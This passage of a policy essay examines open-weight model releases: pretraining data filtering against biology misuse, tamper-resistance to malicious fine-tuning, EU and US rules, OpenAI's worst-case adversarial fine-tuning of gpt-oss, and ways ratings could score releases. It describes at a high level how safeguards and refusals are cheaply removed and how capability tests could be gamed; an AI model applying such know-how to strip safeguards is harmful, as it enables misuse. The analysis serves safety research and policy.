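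The filtered models scored around chance on the harder version and did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed, more than ten times what the late-stage defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might do, didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly broke the late-stage defences. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so the computing power it needs is a poor reason not to try it.

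There are several reasons for caution:

- The models were tiny by current standards. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many weights, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in front of the models, the filtered ones answered questions about it well. Adding a late-stage defence helped, but nothing held up against fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that someone who can find the right text could read it without the model.
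- The test covered factual knowledge, and someone building a weapon needs practical skills as well. Low scores don't show how much the filtering would hinder a real attempt.
- Training the models on deliberately false biology, which the team expected to strengthen the protection, didn't help.

The later survey by Casper and colleagues has 22 contributors, including Bommasani, Klyman, a FAR.AI researcher and Gray Swan's co-founder Kolter, so several of the groups that rate AI companies were involved. It lists 16 open problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing modified models, releasing models in stages, and tracing where models end up. On training data, Casper and colleagues found that filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole scientific field, but works less well for narrow topics and for behaviour such as toxicity or willingness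 to answer harmful requests. One form of filtering that OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.

Filtering might therefore defend well against biological misuse but poorly against hacking. Few programmers need to know how to make a pathogen more infectious, but a model that can't recognise security flaws is worse at ordinary programming and no use to defenders. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. If filtering can't remove hacking skills without also removing the ones programmers need, there is no lasting safeguard against hacking, the kind of misuse where open models have improved most this year.

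They also question whether resistance measured in training steps means much in practice, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. To their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported deliberately trying to undo its safeguards before release. Other open developers could run this kind of test without waiting for better safeguards.

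Releasing a model in stages doesn't require new technology. A developer can give the model to a small group, watch how they use it, fix what goes wrong and then publish the weights. This keeps most of the benefits of openness, but it helps only with problems that show up before the weights are published.

### What the weights leave out

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies published a letter warning the US government against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Stanford HAI reported that Landay agreed with the instinct behind the letter but thought it didn't go far enough. He said people can download and run an open-weight model but still can't see how the company built it, what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does. He called this kind of release "open distribution" and wants developers to also publish their code, their tools,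 and either the training data or an account of it that outsiders can audit.

The Open Source Initiative likewise accepts that weights are immediately useful to people who want to avoid depending on one supplier, but says that weights alone don't give them what they need to use, study, share and modify an AI system. Few developers offer more than weights, and Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the information about training data that the Initiative's definition requires.

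This weakens the argument that releasing weights lets outsiders check a company's claims, since many of those claims are about things the weights don't show. Even benchmark scores are hard to trust, because a model trained on the test questions will score higher than it should, and nobody can rule this out without information about the training data. As Kapoor and colleagues write, releasing weights makes some kinds of transparency possible but doesn't guarantee them.

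Missing information also makes it harder to judge safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data. None explained precisely what they had removed, how, or whether the filtering worked. An open developer that filtered its data and published the details would answer some of both camps' concerns, because outsiders could check the claim and the protection might still work after the weights were released.

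### What evidence can settle

Some of this dispute is about facts. Researchers largely agree that outsiders can remove most current safeguards, and they can measure the lag, though their estimates differ by several months. They could also find out whether filtering works in models as large as the leading ones. The hardest factual question is how much harm people do with open models that they wouldn't have done otherwise, because misuse of a downloaded model is difficult to trace. Better incident reporting would help, but some harm will probably go undetected.

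Other parts are value judgements. Even if everyone agreed that releasing a model had a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster and was certain to help thousands of researchers and small companies, they could still disagree about whether to release it. They could also disagree about who should have the burden of proof when evidence is missing, as it was for most kinds of misuse in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added risk before concluding that open models were dangerous. Someone more worried about irreversible mistakes would want evidence of safety first, since a developer that waits can still release later.

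Responsibility is a value judgement too. A company whose model added almost nothing to what people could already download has done little harm by releasing it, but has helped make such releases normal. A developer can also be careless without doing any damage. If Amazon had published Ergo without testing it for dangerous abilities, Kimi's earlier release would have limited the harm, but it wouldn't have made Amazon's decision responsible.

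## Rating a release by what the model can do

Publishing a weak model's weights does little harm, but publishing a very capable model's weights could do a lot, so a rating could score each release by what the model can do. European law already works roughly this way, as did OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before it released the models in August 2025. The White House's voluntary testing scheme, by contrast, exempts American open models as a class, at least for now. The choice of rule can decide who ranks higher, because a rating that credits or penalises every release equally can't separate a company with a small, well-tested open model from one that publishes a frontier model but no safety tests.

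### Two ways to draw the line

One option is an absolute standard, under which a developer may publish any model that couldn't seriously help someone cause a catastrophe and must hold back any that could. The other is a marginal standard, which compares the model with what people can already get. If somebody has already published a dangerous model, a second model that is just as dangerous fails the absolute standard but passes the marginal one.

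A marginal line can also rise over time. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every one passes, and after ten releases the best open model may be far more capable than anyone would have accepted at the start. An absolute line prevents this, but it can require a company to withhold a model even when withholding it protects nobody because people can already download an equally capable one.

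### European law

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives four main duties to companies that provide general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for free and open-source models, and Article 54(6) excuses their providers from appointing a representative in the EU. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out that these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

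Not every downloadable model qualifies for the EU's open-source exemptions. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the developer can't make money from the model and has to publish its architecture, weights and information on how to use it. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* adds that a licence fails if it allows only non-commercial use, or if it requires firms with more than a certain number of users to get a further licence. Llama's licence has such a user threshold, so Llama probably doesn't qualify.

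Models with "systemic risk" lose the relief altogether. Article 51 defines these as models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model is an exception. Article 55 requires companies to test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties apply to open-source models too.

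An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 training calculations a second, so one chip at full speed would take about 2.8 million hours to reach the threshold. Meta reported 7.38 million chip-hours for the Llama 4 models combined. If the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, they did about 1.1 × 10^25 calculations, but Meta spread these over more than one model, so it's unclear whether any single model crossed the threshold.

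Computing power is easy to measure but a crude guide to danger. A model above the threshold may be unremarkable by the time it comes out, and a smaller one with the right training may be good at hacking. The rules also barely cover people who modify models. According to CADE, someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it mainly if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

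The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also has a marginal test. Signatories don't have to protect a model's weights from theft if people can already download a more capable model, and the commitment ends when a company publishes the weights itself. Wang and colleagues allowed no such exception when they scored companies on the White House commitments.

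The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The rules on general-purpose models are separate, and the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, including Llama 4, which came out in April 2025.

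### American policy

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president, recommended against restricting open weights. It thought the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

Two years later, the White House wrote a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government still hadn't published it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it wouldn't apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American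 media, reported that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would be tested, but that open models might have to be tested later if their abilities jumped.

The exemption therefore seems to depend partly on open models staying behind. Relaxing the rules for them is still odd, because testing before release matters more when a developer can't withdraw the model. The likely reason for the exemption is competition. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made that request in December.

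Congress is also considering three bills on frontier models, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- *The SAFE AI Act*, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended things their models do to other people.
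- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking.
- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues don't include the treatment of open weights among the differences they describe. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention it either. But the same rule can affect open and closed models differently. Approval before release would work equally well for both. The act would also allow emergency orders to stop a model, but these couldn't stop downloaded copies, and liability would be harder to apply once a stranger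 had retrained the model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By most estimates, open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so people could probably download an open model as capable as today's best closed models before those measures applied.

Under an agreement with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Meta and Nvidia publish model weights, so the auditors might look at some open models. Mistral and the Chinese developers aren't part of the agreement.

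### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if attackers modified it. Open developers had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that this tests only the version the developer ships, which a determined attacker would change. So they altered copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to try to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept those copies private. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

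OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that the tests had to answer. The absolute question was whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The marginal question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

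For the absolute test, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. In biology, the altered copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own benchmarks and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3. In hacking, the extra training barely helped, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High.

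To test how much gpt-oss would add to what open models could already do, OpenAI's researchers compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the four in biology. When they compared the ordinary version, another open model usually did about as well. They concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology, but not much, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

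The researchers didn't alter the three competing models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is safer than understating the danger. Other weaknesses could have made it look less dangerous. The training dataset was fairly small and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, the model's tools were simple, and many of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI also judged its own model against a level it had set itself, although SecureBio ran some of the tests.

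The researchers warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach the High level without any one release standing out, so they wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. They also thought that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new safeguards to release weights safely.

### Four ways to score a release

Wren and Osprey are two invented companies. Wren publishes the weights of a small model that summarises documents. It tested the model and deliberately altered copies of it, and its published results show that the copies are much less useful to an attacker than models people can already download. Osprey publishes the weights of a model nearly as good as the best closed ones, but no results from tests for dangerous abilities.

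Leaving aside the releases and the tests, Wren earns 55 points out of 100. Osprey earns 60 because it is a bigger company with better written policies. Suppose a release can add or subtract 10 points. A rating could use any of four rules:

- *Credit every release*: each company gets 10 points for publishing weights.
- *Penalise every release*: each company loses 10 points.
- *Score against tested ability*: a company gains 10 points if good tests show that the model is below the danger line. It loses 10 if the model is above the line, or if the model is close to the frontier and the company hasn't published tests.
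- *Use separate scales*: the rating reports openness and safety as two scores and never adds them up.

| Rule | Wren | Osprey | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points for the release | 55 | 60 | Osprey |
| Credit every release | 65 | 70 | Osprey |
| Penalise every release | 45 | 50 | Osprey |
| Score against tested ability | 65 | 50 | Wren |
| Separate scales: openness | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 | Tie |
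| Separate scales: safety, ignoring the release | 55 | 60 | Osprey |
| Separate scales: safety, using tested ability | 65 | 50 | Wren |

If a rating credits every release, or penalises every release, both companies' scores change by the same amount and Osprey stays five points ahead. If it scores releases against the models' tested ability, Wren leads by 15. Wren would still lead, 65 to 60, if the rating gave Osprey no points for its untested release instead of deducting some.

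With separate scales, the result depends on how the safety scale treats the release. Under this rule, a rater still has to decide whether an untested frontier release is a safety problem.

The first two rules matter more when the ranking includes a closed company. Suppose a third company, Heron, has 57 points and publishes no weights. Heron ranks between Osprey and Wren if the rating ignores releases, last if companies gain points for every release, and first if they lose points for every release. If the rating depends on the tested ability of released models, the order is Wren, Heron, Osprey.

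Changing the rule would achieve little unless the raters also gave the indicator more weight. If reviewers weight every indicator equally, the best result on the AI Safety Index's fine-tuning indicator earns about 1.9 more points out of 100 than the worst. If Wren got the best result on such an indicator and Osprey the worst, Osprey would still be about three points ahead.

### What each rule needs, and how to game it

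Crediting every release takes the least evidence, because the rater only has to check that the download works and read the licence. A company can game this by publishing an old or minor model and keeping its best one closed, so the rater has to decide which model counts. The rule also encourages Osprey to publish its next model, however dangerous it is.

A rule that penalises every release is just as easy to check, but a company can avoid the penalty by presenting a closed model as its flagship while it publishes the weights of a slightly weaker one. The rule also gives Wren no reason to test its model, because Wren gets 45 points whether or not it does, and it favours closed models with weak safeguards, such as Grok 4.5.

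Scoring a release by the model's tested abilities requires much more information. A rater would want results for modified copies as well as the released model, a list of the models the company compared it with, and a danger threshold that the company or the rater had set in advance. The rater would also need to know how hard the testers had tried. A company that wanted a low result could exploit the weaknesses that Wallace and colleagues acknowledged in their own tests, using little training data, basic tools and easy proxy tests, and then report the numbers truthfully. It could also wait until a rival had released an equally dangerous model, and then pass a test of marginal risk, which measures only the danger added beyond existing models, that it would have failed before the rival's release.

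Outsiders can catch some of this cheating by repeating the tests on a downloaded copy, but only after the release. A rater could partly solve this by giving credit only for tests that outsiders checked before the weights came out.

The points in the example also give Osprey reasonable incentives. It has 50 points now. It would have 70 if it had tested the model and found it safe, 60 if it had kept the model closed, and still 50 if it had published the weights along with tests showing that the model was dangerous. A company that suspects its model is dangerous therefore does best by not releasing the weights. But Osprey could also have reached 60 by keeping the model closed without testing it, so the rating would need to score the testing of closed models somewhere else.

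Rating openness and safety on separate scales requires evidence for both, and the safety evidence is more expensive. The obvious way to game separate scales is to advertise only the better score. For example, Osprey could tell customers that it has full marks for openness and leave out its safety score. If one organisation published both scores, it could at least base them on the same model, whereas the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index often judge a company on different models.
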